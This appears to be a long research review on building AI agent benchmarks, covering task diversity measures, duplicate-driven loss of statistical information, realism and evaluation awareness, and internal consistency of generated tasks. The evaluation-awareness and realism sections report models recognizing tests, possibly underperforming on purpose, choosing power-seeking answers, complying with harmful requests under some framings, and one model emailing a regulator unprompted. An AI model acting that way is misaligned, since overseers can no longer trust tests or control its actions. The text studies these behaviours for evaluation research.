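For three completely different tasks, K has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. All three eigenvalues of K/3 are 1/3, and the score is exp(ln 3) = 3. If two of the three tasks are identical, the eigenvalues are 2/3, 1/3 and 0. The score is then exp(0.270 + 0.366), or about 1.89, which is slightly below 2 because one distinct task occurs twice as often as the other.

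The Vendi score depends heavily on the similarity measure. If the two matching tasks have a similarity of 0.9 instead of 1, the score rises to about 2.16. But three tasks that all have a similarity of 0.6 to one another score almost the same, 2.15, even though none is a near-copy of another. Embeddings often give fairly high similarities to unrelated tasks of the same general kind, so the score is more useful for comparing two sets than as a literal count of distinct tasks.

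A more common measure is the average distance between all pairs, which can hide large numbers of copies. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, made up of 50 copies of one task and 50 of an unrelated one. If distance is 1 minus similarity, the average distance is 0.505. A set of 100 tasks in which every pair is 0.505 apart has the same average, but the Vendi score is 2 for the first set and about 20 for the second.

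*Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 measures on sets of 10,000 items whose true order of diversity was known. The sets differed in the number of topics, how evenly the items were spread over them, or how far apart the topics were. On Wikipedia sentences, the Vendi score had an average rank correlation of 0.77 with the true order, and the best measure, graph entropy, had 0.88. Su and colleagues advise against using the average distance, although it did better with one of the other embedding models they tried. None of these tests involved agent tasks, and an embedding measure can detect that two differently worded tasks need the same actions only if the embedding reflects those actions.

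### Comparing sequences of actions

For agent tasks, one can compare the reference solutions instead of the instructions. A tool sequence is the ordered list of tools in a reference solution, without the arguments passed to each tool. The edit distance between two sequences is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other.

*A Matter of TASTE* (Keren, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) uses a weighted edit distance. Replacing a tool with one that does a similar job adds 0.33 to the distance, replacing it with another of the same type (both read data, or both change it) adds 0.66, and every other edit adds 1. For example, suppose an agent has to look up an airline reservation, search direct flights and change the booking. The same task with a search for one-stop flights instead is 0.33 away. A task in which the agent looks up the reservation and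 cancels it is 1.66 away, because deleting the search adds 1 and replacing the change with a cancellation adds 0.66.

This measure would correctly match the library and sailing club requests, but it misses differences in reasoning. Finding the earliest hour when all four dentists are free takes the same calendar calls as finding the hour when most of them are free. Reference solutions may also list only the actions that change something, as in the telecom tasks of τ²-Bench. Every task that the agent should refuse would then have the same empty sequence, whatever rule it tests.

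Keren and colleagues found that the 50 airline tasks in a corrected version of τ²-Bench had only 30 distinct tool sequences. They blame this repetition on the usual order of work, in which an author writes a scenario and then works out the tool calls, without checking which combinations are missing.

### TASTE: choosing the actions first

TASTE, the method that Keren and colleagues propose, reverses this order. It begins by sampling tool sequences. A simple statistical model chooses each tool on the basis of the previous two, using two tables of counts, one from plausible sequences and one from implausible ones. The probability of the next tool is proportional to

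(S⁺ / S⁻)ᵀ,

where S⁺ and S⁻ are the tool's smoothed frequencies after those two tools in the plausible and implausible tables. The exponent T starts at 3 and falls toward 1 during training.

Gemini 3 Flash judges whether each sampled sequence could come from a realistic request, and its verdict updates the tables. If it rejects a sequence, it also marks the steps that caused the rejection, such as changing a reservation after canceling it. After 3,000 attempts, the judge accepted 86.7% of the sampled airline sequences, compared with 6.7% when tools were picked at random. The sampler was trained on the same kind of verdict, so these figures measure agreement with the judge.

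The program next draws 2,000 different sequences and groups them by weighted edit distance, making one group for each task the benchmark needs. From each group it takes the medoid, the sequence with the smallest total distance to the others. Choosing central sequences avoids filling the benchmark with unusual ones. If the judge rejects a medoid, the program replaces it with the next closest sequence in the group.

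Gemini 3 Flash writes the task only after the sequence of tool calls has been chosen. In one call, it invents a scenario and an instruction that lead to that sequence, and in another it creates the database records. A program confirms that the sequence runs. A second agent then attempts the task with the reference tool calls as hints, shuffled and with some details hidden. If it succeeds, the task counts as solvable.

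Keren and colleagues tested this check on older tasks that other researchers had already corrected. It passed none of the eight faulty airline tasks. For retail they report a precision of 0.97, meaning that 97% of the tasks it passed were valid. High precision was easier to reach because most of the tasks were valid to begin with, and their figures imply that the check passed about two of the nine faulty retail tasks.

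In the last step, Gemini 3 Pro makes the task harder without changing the tool sequence. In one airline task, the original user gives both reservation numbers and explains each step. In the harder version, he withholds the numbers, has a second booking to a different New York airport, insists on paying with a card that isn't in his profile, and demands $150 in compensation. If the harder version fails the checks, the pipeline tries a milder one, and if that fails too, it uses the original.

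The result is τᶜ-Bench, which has as many tasks as τ²-Bench in each of the three subjects and cost $725 to generate. In the table below, the first number is for the corrected τ²-Bench and the second for τᶜ-Bench.

| Reference solutions | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 50 | 114 | 114 |
| Distinct tool sequences | 30 → 50 | 75 → 114 | 94 → 114 |
| Average length | 2.84 → 11.36 | 4.82 → 10.66 | 4.53 → 6.50 |
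| Average weighted edit distance | 3.76 → 8.42 | 4.89 → 7.07 | 4.32 → 5.50 |
| Share of tool n-grams that are distinct | 0.37 → 0.78 | 0.39 → 0.65 | 0.38 → 0.71 |

Some of this improvement is automatic. The sampler doesn't allow repeated sequences, so every τᶜ-Bench task has a different one. Edit distances also grow with length, and the new airline sequences are four times as long. Per step, their average distance fell from 1.32 to 0.74. The rise in distinct n-grams is better evidence, because longer sequences give more opportunities for repetition. Keren and colleagues also compared the shortest successful run for each task, and found that the number of distinct sequences rose for airline and retail but fell slightly for telecom, from 107 to 102.

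The scores fell as well. The next table shows the share of tasks completed when Gemini 3 Flash played the user.

| Agent | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.72 → 0.34 | 0.88 → 0.44 | 0.90 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.57 → 0.49 | 0.92 → 0.59 | 0.55 → 0.44 |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 0.49 → 0.41 | 0.47 → 0.47 | 0.53 → 0.48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.72 → 0.64 | 0.67 → 0.54 | 0.81 → 0.72 |

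Keren and colleagues summarize the result for Gemini 3 Flash as a fall from 0.82–0.94 to 0.28–0.61. The 0.28 comes from a stricter score that requires success in all three runs. On single runs, the scores fall to 0.44–0.61.

The drops in scores are weak evidence about duplicates, because the last step made the tasks harder on purpose. In an extension to AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write code to operate apps, new combinations of tools alone didn't lower two agents' scores much. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 87.5% of a sample of the original tasks and 86% of the new tasks before hardening, but only 56% afterward. Gemini 3 Flash went from 75% to 84% and then to 50%.

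Starting from the tool sequence can also lead to strange requests. In one retail task, the sequence includes three calls for the list of product categories, so the user asks to see it again and then claims to have closed it by accident.

### The same successes and failures

Two tasks can require different tools and still be redundant if the same models succeed at both. *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory* (2025) measures this for pairs of generated questions by counting the models that get one question right and the other wrong, which is the Hamming distance. If five models score 1, 1, 0, 1, 0 on one question and 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 on another, the distance is 1. The paper uses the average distance over all pairs as a measure of variety.

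Comparing tasks by which models pass them is the only one of the four comparisons that uses models' behavior, but it needs results from many models to be informative. Five models can produce only 2⁵ = 32 pass/fail patterns, so many tasks in a benchmark of 200 must share a pattern. Any two tasks that every model completes also have a distance of zero, even if one involves a calendar and the other a spreadsheet.

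The average also depends on how difficult the tasks are. If a model succeeds on a share p of unrelated tasks, its results on two random tasks differ with probability 2p(1 − p). That is 50% when p is 0.5 but 18% when p is 0.9. A developer could therefore make an easy benchmark appear more varied just by making it harder.

Tasks with the same meaning can also produce different results. In *DiagnosticIQ*, De Silva, Patel and colleagues (2026) changed the wording and the order of the options in multiple-choice questions about industrial maintenance. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 58.4% of the changed questions correctly, but got both versions right only 51.5% of the time. Near-copies can therefore help test whether a model is consistent, as long as nobody counts them as separate evidence of ability.

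### How much information repeated tasks lose

If an agent tends to succeed or fail on several tasks together, their results contain less information than the same number of independent results. Suppose n tasks form groups of m, each result has variance σ², and any two results in the same group have correlation ρ. There are n(m − 1) ordered pairs within groups, and each contributes a covariance of ρσ². The variance of the average score is therefore

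(nσ² + n(m − 1)ρσ²) / n² = (σ² / n) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

Independent tasks would give σ² / n, so the effective sample size is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies this formula to safety prompts written from templates and in families of paraphrases. For a benchmark of 200 tasks in groups of four, with a correlation of 0.3, the effective sample size is 200 / 1.9, or about 105. If an agent succeeds 80% of the time, the standard error rises from 2.8 to 3.9 percentage points. With a correlation of 1, the effective sample size would be only 50. A weaker correlation can have the same effect in larger groups. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.1, the effective sample size is also about 105.

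DiagnosticIQ is a more extreme case. A program made 5,180 of its questions from 118 expert-written rules, or about 44 questions per rule. De Silva and colleagues report a correlation of 0.896 among questions from the same rule. By the formula, the 5,180 questions are equivalent to about 130 independent ones.

That estimate is probably too low. When they calculated confidence intervals directly from the accuracy on each rule, the intervals were 3.2 times as wide as those that treat all questions as independent. The 5,180 questions are therefore equivalent to about 500 independent ones (5,180 / 3.2²), which is still a reduction of about 90%. The spread in accuracy between rules also fits a correlation nearer 0.2 than 0.9.

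The top two models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were 0.8 points apart on these questions. If they were equally good, the probability of a gap at least this large would be 15% under a test that treats the questions as independent and 51% under one based on rules.

As with category quotas, the mix of questions also affects the score. Air handling units make up 58% of the whole DiagnosticIQ benchmark. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 77.4% when each of the 5,180 questions counted equally, but 73.5% when each type of equipment counted equally.

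Grouping can matter even when tasks aren't near-copies. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) looks at MMLU-Pro, a question-answering benchmark with 14 subjects and about 859 questions in each. When two models answer the same questions, grouping matters if the gap between them is similar within a subject. The typical within-subject correlation of this gap was only 0.001, but in groups this large it nearly doubled the variance of the estimated overall gap. Of the nine neighboring pairs among the ten best models, the benchmark couldn't separate four before accounting for this correlation and six after.

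*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which a developer can calculate from the results without guessing ρ. For every pair of tasks in a group, the developer multiplies the two scores' deviations from the average score. If the agent tends to succeed on both tasks or fail on both, these products are mostly positive and increase the estimated error. The developer still has to choose the groups, and shared tool sequences seem a better basis for them than shared personas.

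Correcting for duplicates after the test can fail in small benchmarks. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) compares several kinds of confidence interval for grouped questions. Only the intervals from a Bayesian model that represented the groups contained the true score as often as they should at every sample size. For a benchmark with 200 tasks or fewer, it is safer to remove duplicates before the test.

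### Listing earlier tasks in the prompt

One way to prevent duplicates is to show the generator what it has already written and ask for something else. Wang, Ling and colleagues (2023) did this in *GENSIM* with tasks for a simulated robot arm. They gave GPT-4 a list of existing tasks and asked for one that was sufficiently different. Once the program for the new task worked, they used the model to decide whether to add it to the list. They started with ten tasks written by people and ended up with more than 100.

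Islam and colleagues used a stricter prompt, which listed every accepted question from the same chapter and ruled out any new question that relied on the same concept, method or reasoning, even in a different scenario. The embedding filter still removed 151 questions, about 7.5% of those that had passed the other checks. More may have broken the rule, since a filter that compares meanings can miss questions that use the same method in different stories. The researchers did no run without the list, so it's unclear how many duplicates the instruction prevented.

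The list in the prompt is rarely complete. The finished benchmarks have about 22 questions per chapter, which fit easily, but several thousand agent tasks with their environments would not fit. Pipelines that send many requests at once, as Mazaheri and Mazaheri's did, also can't list the tasks that are still being written.

The list can also push the generator toward existing tasks, because every entry is an example of what a task looks like. In GenSim, one new task combined the original tasks of inserting a block into a fixture and putting a block into a bowl of a certain color. Such a combination is new in one sense, but it keeps the benchmark close to the original tasks.

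A more basic problem is that a generator can follow the instruction by changing only the story, so the sailing club request looks new beside the library request. Listing tool sequences instead of stories would address this, but models also repeat themselves when they write sequences. Keren and colleagues gave GPT-6 Luna the airline's rules, its tools and the original sequences, and had it write 100 sequences. Of these, 56 were distinct, compared with 68 of 100 from TASTE's sampler before any filtering. GPT-6 Luna used the individual tools slightly more evenly than the sampler did, so the repetition came from how it combined them. Nobody checked whether the sequences in either set were plausible.

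Garg and colleagues instead have GPT-4o write three variants of a coding problem, and a program keeps the two least similar to the problems already in the set. Later checks can undo part of the gain in diversity. When the researchers removed problems whose solutions failed their own tests, the remaining set was less novel than the first drafts, probably because GPT-4o had more trouble solving the unusual problems. A developer should therefore measure diversity again after the last filter.

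## Whether a generated task is realistic

A benchmark without duplicates can still be full of requests that nobody would make. Developers often call their tasks realistic, but the word has at least three meanings. A task is plausible if somebody could reasonably ask for it. A benchmark is representative if each kind of task makes up about the same share of the benchmark as of real requests. A task is indistinguishable from real use if a model can't detect that it is a test.

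### Plausible, representative, indistinguishable

The clinic task is plausible, since office managers do move meetings. But all 46 of its calendar entries start and end on the hour, which would be unusual in a real clinic. An agent could notice this and suspect a test.

A set of tasks can be indistinguishable from real requests without being representative of what most people ask. If a developer copied 100 requests from beekeepers who use an AI assistant, every task would be genuine, but an agent's score on them might differ a lot from its score on more typical requests. A task can also seem realistic to an agent but not to an expert. For example, a request to fit a root canal into a ten-minute appointment might look ordinary to an agent, although no dentist would make it.

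In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) found tasks that were plausible but still recognizable as tests. They showed models transcripts of tests and of real use, and asked several questions about each one. For tasks from SWE-bench and from GDPval, a benchmark of professional work, GPT-5.4 almost always answered that the likely motivation was practical. But when asked where the same transcripts came from, it usually identified them as tests.

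Reviewers mostly rate how plausible a task is. AgentSynth's 87% rating for feasibility and realism, for example, doesn't measure how often people request such tasks or whether an agent would suspect it was being tested.

### SynAE: comparing generated tasks with real ones

To check whether a benchmark is representative, a developer needs real requests to compare it with. *SynAE* (Wang, Maddi and colleagues, 2026) describes measures for this comparison, which cover the validity, fidelity and diversity of a generated set. Each item in its data is a record of a conversation, with the user's instructions, the assistant's replies, the reference tool calls and the final output.

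Validity here is the share of items whose tool calls or outputs accomplish the instruction. A model judge decides whether they do, unless the developer supplies a program to check. This measure is narrower than Zhu and colleagues' task validity, because a task with a perfect reference solution may still test the wrong ability.

Fidelity is similarity to the real data. One measure compares how often each tool occurs. If p(f) is tool f's share of all calls in the real data and q(f) is its share in the generated data, the distance is

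tool usage distance = ½ Σ |p(f) − q(f)|,

where the sum runs over all the tools. Suppose that real calls are 50% searches, 30% filters and 20% saves, while generated calls are 70%, 20% and 10%. The distance is ½ × (0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1) = 0.2. Zero would mean identical shares, and 1 would mean that the two sets had no tools in common.

Other fidelity measures compare the number of tool calls per task, which tools tend to follow which, the length and number of messages, and how closely each reply relates to the message before it. Two more measures, precision and recall, use embeddings. Precision is the share of generated items that lie close to a real one, and recall is the share of real items that lie close to a generated one. SynAE can also run agents on the real and generated sets to check whether the agents succeed equally often on both and rank in the same order.

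SynAE measures diversity with the Vendi score and attribute diversity. For attribute diversity, the developer chooses attributes, such as the city and the type of attraction in a travel task, and the score is high when the items are spread evenly over the possible combinations.

Wang and colleagues deliberately damaged existing data to see whether the measures respond to known faults. Most of their results are for T1, a set of 225 conversations about tourist attractions. In one test, they blanked out words at random and had a model fill the gaps. In another, they filled part of the set with copies of a single conversation. In both tests, Llama 3.1 8B wrote new tool calls and outputs to go with the changed conversations.

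| Version of T1 | Precision of outputs | Recall of outputs | Vendi score of instructions | Attribute diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.00 | 1.00 | 9.8 | 4.26 |
| 90% of words blanked and refilled | 0.24 | 0.69 | 25.0 | 2.55 |
| 90% copies of one conversation | 0.88 | 0.49 | 1.5 | 0.56 |
| Only copies of one conversation | 0.99 | 0.004 | 1.0 | 0 |

A set made entirely of copies has almost perfect precision, because every copy resembles something real, so the copying shows up only in recall and the diversity measures. The refilled conversations, by contrast, have low precision and a high Vendi score. Their wording is more varied than the original's, but their attribute diversity is lower because the requests cover cities and attractions less evenly. Wang and colleagues describe the refilled conversations as more diverse than the original, which is true only of the wording.

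In a third test, they kept the instructions but replaced correct tool inputs or outputs with wrong ones. Validity fell almost exactly in proportion to the share of items they had altered. They also had a model write new conversations from a few examples. Using three examples instead of one raised precision but lowered recall, even though scores on simpler measures, such as the share of vocabulary shared with the real data, always improved with more examples. They conclude that no single measure is enough.

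In a case study of how these measures could guide a developer, Wang and colleagues removed most of the T1 conversations about four types of attraction, including sports and food. This lowered diversity from 0.72 to 0.48. They then tried to restore the missing types, first by swapping keywords and then by generating new conversations with NVIDIA's NeMo tool. The scores below are averages of several measures, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

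| Data | Validity | Fidelity | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skewed set | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.48 |
| Keywords swapped | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| NeMo with Llama 3.1 8B | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| NeMo with Nemotron Nano 9B | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.61 |
| NeMo with GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.70 |

Swapping keywords turned a request for art attractions in Canada into one for sporting attractions. But the assistant might still ask next whether the user prefers museums or concerts, and then use its tools to search for art. A developer who checked only diversity would have counted the swap as a success. A persona template can cause the same mismatch if a program changes a profession or a city in a finished task without regenerating the rest.

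The skewed set scores 1.00 for fidelity because it serves as the real data in this exercise. A fidelity score therefore can't show that the reference data is itself lopsided. This matters for all the results, since the "real" data in every experiment came from existing benchmarks, not from users. A developer with no record of real use can still measure validity and diversity, but not fidelity.

The models were also small. The judge, Mistral-7B, showed only moderate to good agreement with human labels on 100 items (a Cohen's kappa of 0.61, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). A validity difference between 0.98 and 0.99 is therefore meaningless, but the fall to 0.82 is probably real. The three agents had between one and eight billion parameters. One of them succeeded on 96% of the original T1 tasks, but on 64% of the tasks Nemotron generated at a low temperature (a setting for randomness) and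 30% of those it generated at a higher one. Stronger agents might show a smaller gap. A better judge would be cheap, since Wang and colleagues estimate that GPT-5.4-mini would cost less than $5 per dataset.

### Questions written by models and by people

A developer without user records can compare generated items with items that people wrote. In 2024, researchers did this with about 24,500 multiple-choice safety questions from the collection by Perez and colleagues. People wrote roughly a third of the questions, and models wrote the rest.

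Using embeddings of the questions and their answer options, a simple classifier could separate human-written from model-written questions about a desire for power with 99% accuracy. This surprised the researchers, who had trouble telling the two apart when they read questions one at a time. A language model that compared samples identified possible differences in formality, readability, real-world context and topic. Formatting may also have helped the classifier, since only the human-written questions had uniform headings.

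They then generated new questions with a newer model, better examples and more varied prompts. The classifier's accuracy fell to 70%, still well above the 50% that guessing would achieve on equal numbers of human-written and generated questions. To get even this result, they had to extract common topics from the human-written questions and tell the generator to write about them. They left those topics out of their final version because they didn't want to limit its range.

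Models also answered the two kinds of question differently. Across 16 categories, the gap averaged 14 percentage points for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Claude 3 Haiku. It shrank to two or three points with the new questions and the borrowed topics. The most extreme case was Claude 3 Haiku choosing the power-seeking answer to 25% of the human-written questions and 88% of the model-written ones. However, the researchers also found that the answer key for this category was inverted. If the 88% comes from the uncorrected key, the true figure is 12%, which means Haiku chose the power-seeking answer less often on the model-written questions than on the human-written ones.

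GPT-4o-mini, acting as a judge, nevertheless rated the model-written questions higher, with an average of 8.1 out of 10 against 7.2 for the human-written ones. The scoring guide probably explains much of this gap. A question that directly asks what the model would prefer could get at most 7, while higher marks required a situation in which the model has to choose what to do. The two highest marks also required one of the answers to be "sophisticated and intelligent". Language models readily produce elaborate scenarios and polished answers, so their questions can score well under such a guide even if no real user would write them.

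People wrote the human-written questions for a test, so these are not a sample of real use either, and some had errors. The 99% figure therefore shows that a generator's questions differ from those of a group of human test writers, but not which are closer to what users ask.

### When an agent recognizes a test

An agent may behave differently if it suspects it is being tested. It might be more careful than usual, deliberately underperform, or look for a shortcut to the answer. It could also become careless because it assumes its actions have no consequences. In the clinic task, an agent might email the dentists without rechecking the time because it expects no dentist to read the message.

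Models are fairly good at recognizing tests. Li and colleagues collected 413 test transcripts and 333 transcripts of real use, and asked 12 models to tell them apart. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a random test transcript gets a higher "test" score than a random real one, which is 0.5 for guessing. The models scored from 0.76 to 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 highest. Among the models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest from each company did best, so models released since then may well do better.

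These figures are closer to an upper limit than to what happens in an ordinary run, because Li and colleagues asked the models directly. An agent that could recognize a test when asked might never think about it while working. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) similarly points out that asking a model whether an interaction was a test doesn't reveal whether it recognized the test while answering. Counting how often agents mention a test can give too low a figure, since an agent can suspect one without mentioning it.

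Whether a model recognizes a test matters most for safety tests, because models that mention being tested often behave more safely. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested. It is less clear how much recognition changes scores on ordinary office tasks, where the agent usually has the same reason to do well whether or not the office is real.

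The agent that produced a transcript also affects how real it looks. When Li and colleagues had six models judge real conversations involving each of the six, all six rated the ones with Claude models as more lifelike. The model in the conversation explained about 11% of the variation in the scores. A developer comparing generated tasks with real ones should therefore use transcripts from the same agent for both.

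An agent may also recognize a test from either the task or the environment, and the fix depends on which. Rewriting the clinic instruction, for example, won't help if the calendar is what makes the agent suspicious. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, separates the two by running real coding tasks from the institute's own staff in the test environment. If an agent recognizes those as tests too, the environment is the cause. The same method would work for generated office tasks.

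Some tasks may look like tests however well a developer writes them. One example from the case study is high-stakes situations where nobody is likely to use a model yet.

### Does natural wording change behavior?

In *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate*, Xiong, Bhargava and colleagues (2025) tried to make test questions look more like real use. They started with 371 role-play scenarios in which a character has a reason to lie. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote seven versions of each scenario to make it more natural. A probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, then picked the version that looked most like real use.

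Six models answered both the original and the rewritten questions. On average, deceptive answers fell by 25 percentage points on the rewritten questions, while honest answers and refusals each rose by about 13. The models thus behaved better when the questions looked less like a test, whereas people usually worry that they will behave worse.

But the rewriting may have changed the task as well as its style. In one original, the model plays an employee who wants to spread rumors about a rival, Emily, and has to answer a colleague's question about her. In the rewritten version, a user competing with Emily asks the model how to make her look bad. A model might speak a dishonest character's lines but refuse to help a real person harm a coworker, even if it never considers whether it is being tested. Xiong and colleagues checked all 371 rewrites by hand to confirm that the intent was the same,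 but the model's role clearly changed in this example.

Most of the rewrites also scored below the probe's threshold for real use. The share of questions above it rose only from 14.8% to 26.4%. The probe may have been responding to the layout of the prompts instead of their context. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) found that such probes can do this, although it examined only one model, with eight billion parameters.

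Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, found the same weakness in models' own judgments. Some of the 37 open-weight models they tested seemed to recognize tests but were mostly recognizing the format of a benchmark. Gemma 2 9B, for example, had an AUROC of 0.676 on ordinary transcripts but 0.508, close to chance, when format no longer indicated purpose.

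They also added short statements to harmful requests and measured how often 35 models complied. Average compliance was 18.0% with no statement, 12.2% when the prompt described the situation as real, and 13.2% when it mentioned a grader, so the models were more cautious in both cases. Describing the request as hypothetical made some models comply more, one of them by 30 percentage points. Behavior depends on framing, but these results don't fit a simple rule that models behave well only in tests.

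*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough attempt to make simulated tests realistic. In its safety tests, one model invents a scenario and plays both the user and the tools, while the tested model responds. The first model drafts several versions of each step, revises them with advice from a copy of the tested model, and uses the version that the copy rates most lifelike.

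Afterward, the tested model compared pairs of transcripts, one from a test and one from real use, and judged which was more realistic. If it couldn't tell them apart, it would pick the test transcript half the time.

| Tested model | Picked the ordinary test | Picked the refined test | Concerning behavior after refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | Rose |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | Rose |
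| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | Fell |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | Rose |

Even the refined tests were therefore easy to spot. The changes in behavior could also come from differences in the situations tested, rather than from the models recognizing a test. The ordinary tests often confronted GPT-5.5 with documented wrongdoing, an order to ignore it and nobody to turn to, and it reacted drastically, such as by emailing a regulator. The refined tests replaced these situations with harmful requests inside routine work, which Sonnet 4.6 was more likely to go along with.

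Ahlqvist and colleagues measured this drift and found that the refined tests followed their original purpose less closely. The decline was steepest with GPT-5.5, whose advice took the purpose into account only 9% of the time, compared with 49% for Opus 4.8. A generator that rewrites an agent task to sound natural could drift in the same way. If it dropped "the earliest hour" from Lin Yue's request to make it more casual, several times would satisfy the request, but the checker would still accept only one. A developer should therefore check the whole task again after any rewriting.

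### Starting from real requests

A developer can start with something real and change as little as possible, instead of trying to make invented tasks look real. Lim and Neo (2026) did this for coding agents in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*. They cut off genuine sessions partway through and had a model continue each one as the user, steering it toward a situation they wanted to test, such as the agent finding a colleague's password when its own doesn't work.

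A judge compared each transcript with other real sessions and picked the more realistic one. It preferred continued sessions, which began with a stretch of a real session and added at most three exchanges, 42% of the time. It preferred their unaltered originals 43% of the time and scenarios that a model had invented from scratch 29% of the time. This is good evidence for starting from real use, but the real opening gave the continued sessions an advantage, and the comparison used only ten original sessions.

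In *MYPCBENCH*, Jang, Jang and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to personal assistants. They read 2,749 descriptions of how people use OpenClaw, taken from its community's Discord server, and turned them into 184 tasks. They dropped near-duplicates, requests that a simulated computer can't fulfill (such as "call my mom"), and requests for apps outside the 17 they had built. They rewrote the rest to fit a single persona, Michael Scott, the office manager from the television comedy *The Office*. His simulated computer contains 2,398 emails, 679 calendar events and 1,812 bank transactions, and a trip has matching records in several apps.

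In one task, the agent has to send Pam a hundred dollars because she paid for the user last weekend. In another, it has to work out from his past orders what he usually tips on food deliveries. At least two of the researchers reviewed every task on the simulated computer to confirm that the people and places in the task existed and that the answer could be found there.

These tasks are plausible because each one is based on something a person described, but they are not representative, even of OpenClaw users. Removing near-duplicates is the right way to avoid repetition, though it also discards information about how common each request is. If 200 people had wanted a summary of their morning email and one had wanted help with a tax form, one task of each kind would remain.

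An agent could also easily tell that the tasks are a test. It works for a famous fictional character, uses apps with names like HooliMail, and reads in its instructions that "the grader reads your last response to check correctness". It may know some answers from the show, such as Pam's surname, without looking at the contact list.

Some of the gap between these tasks and real use comes from protecting privacy. The descriptions from Discord were anonymized and paraphrased before Jang and colleagues used them, so the typos, the missing details and much of the original wording were already gone. A fictional persona keeps real people's data out of the benchmark, but Jang and colleagues note that it can't show how agents behave with truly sensitive information, such as a medical diagnosis.

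The source is also a single community, people who discuss an AI assistant on Discord. They are probably more technical than most users, and they may post their most impressive uses and leave out the dull ones. A clinic's office manager in Hangzhou is unlikely to be among them. Personas could help fill such gaps. Most tasks would come from real requests, and a generator would use personas to write the rest. If a developer also records how many requests each task represents, the benchmark can give common requests more weight without repeating them.

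## Whether the parts of a task agree with one another

A task is consistent if its persona, instruction, environment, tools, checker and labels all fit the same situation. Even a request copied from a real user makes a faulty task if it mentions a file that the environment lacks. The clinic task is consistent only if the calendar covers all four dentists, the agent can edit entries and send email, and 14:00 on Tuesday is the earliest hour that fits the request.

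These six parts form 15 pairs, and any pair can conflict. Longer tasks also have more details that can be wrong. If each of k details fits the rest with probability q, independently of the others, the whole task is consistent with probability qᵏ. With 20 details and q = 0.99, that is about 82%. This is only a rough guide because a generator's mistakes are probably not independent, but it explains why a model that rarely makes mistakes can still produce many faulty tasks.

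### Kinds of contradiction

Each row below changes one thing in the clinic task.

| Parts that clash | Changed version | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction and environment | The user wants the agent to attach agenda.pdf, which does not exist | No agent can complete the task |
| Instruction and tools | The user wants the agent to text the dentists, but it can only send email | No agent can complete the task |
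| Instruction and checker | The checker requires the subject line "Staff meeting moved", which the user never mentioned | The checker rejects correct work |
| Instruction and checker | The user asks for any hour when all four are free, but the checker accepts only Tuesday at 14:00 | The checker rejects correct work |
| Environment and checker | One dentist has a patient on Tuesday at 14:00, but the checker still expects that hour | The checker rejects correct work and accepts incorrect work |
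| Persona and environment | The persona has four dentists and the calendar has five | "All four dentists" becomes ambiguous |
| Category and instruction | The category is "calendar and email", but the user wants a spreadsheet of invoices | The score for the category is misleading |

The agent never sees the persona, so a conflict between the persona and the rest of the task affects the result only if it carries over into the instruction or the checker. A wrong difficulty label changes what a reader concludes from the score, though not whether the agent succeeds. Bilingual pairs can also be inconsistent, because the two instructions can have different correct answers but share one checker.

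Some contradictions are deliberate. A missing file is a fair test of whether an agent reports the problem instead of inventing the contents, as long as the checker counts that report as correct. Edits made after generation can also introduce contradictions, as happened when Wang and colleagues swapped keywords in finished conversations.

### The graduation reminder

A contradiction is harder to notice when every step of a task works. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSynth*, present an example of this kind, although they chose it to illustrate the quality of their tasks. Their pipeline proposes one small step at a time, has an agent carry it out, and later summarizes the steps into a single instruction. The persona in the example is a senior at Kentucky Wesleyan College, and the steps are as follows:

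1. Search in Chrome for the college's 2024 academic calendar.
2. Find the date of the 2024 graduation ceremony.
3. Open the Calendar application.
4. Scroll back month by month from March 2025 to June 2024.
5. Create an event called "Graduation Day" on the day of the ceremony, with a note to bring the gown and arrive an hour early.
6. Add a reminder one day before the event, which is on May 3, 2024.

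An agent can do all of this. But the scrolling starts in March 2025, which suggests that the computer's date was in that month. By then the ceremony had been over for ten months, and the reminder would have been due on May 2, 2024. Someone adding an old event to a calendar as a record wouldn't set a reminder to bring a gown. The persona doesn't fit either, because a senior in March 2025 would normally graduate in 2025.

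The scrolling also stops at June 2024, one month short of the ceremony in May. This is probably because when an agent completes only part of a step, another model rewrites the step's description to match what the agent did. The agent gets at most ten actions per step, and going from March 2025 back to June 2024 takes nine clicks. The original step may well have been to scroll to May.

Xie and colleagues turn the steps into six test tasks, the first using one step and the last using all six. The fourth task ends with the scrolling, so the agent has to stop at June 2024 "in preparation for viewing or adding the graduation date", which is in May. A sensible agent that went on to May might fail. The fifth and sixth tasks leave the scrolling out. Their instructions read naturally, and one notices the problem only by comparing them with the date on the computer. The second task asks for the date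 and time of the ceremony, although the step behind it involved only the date.

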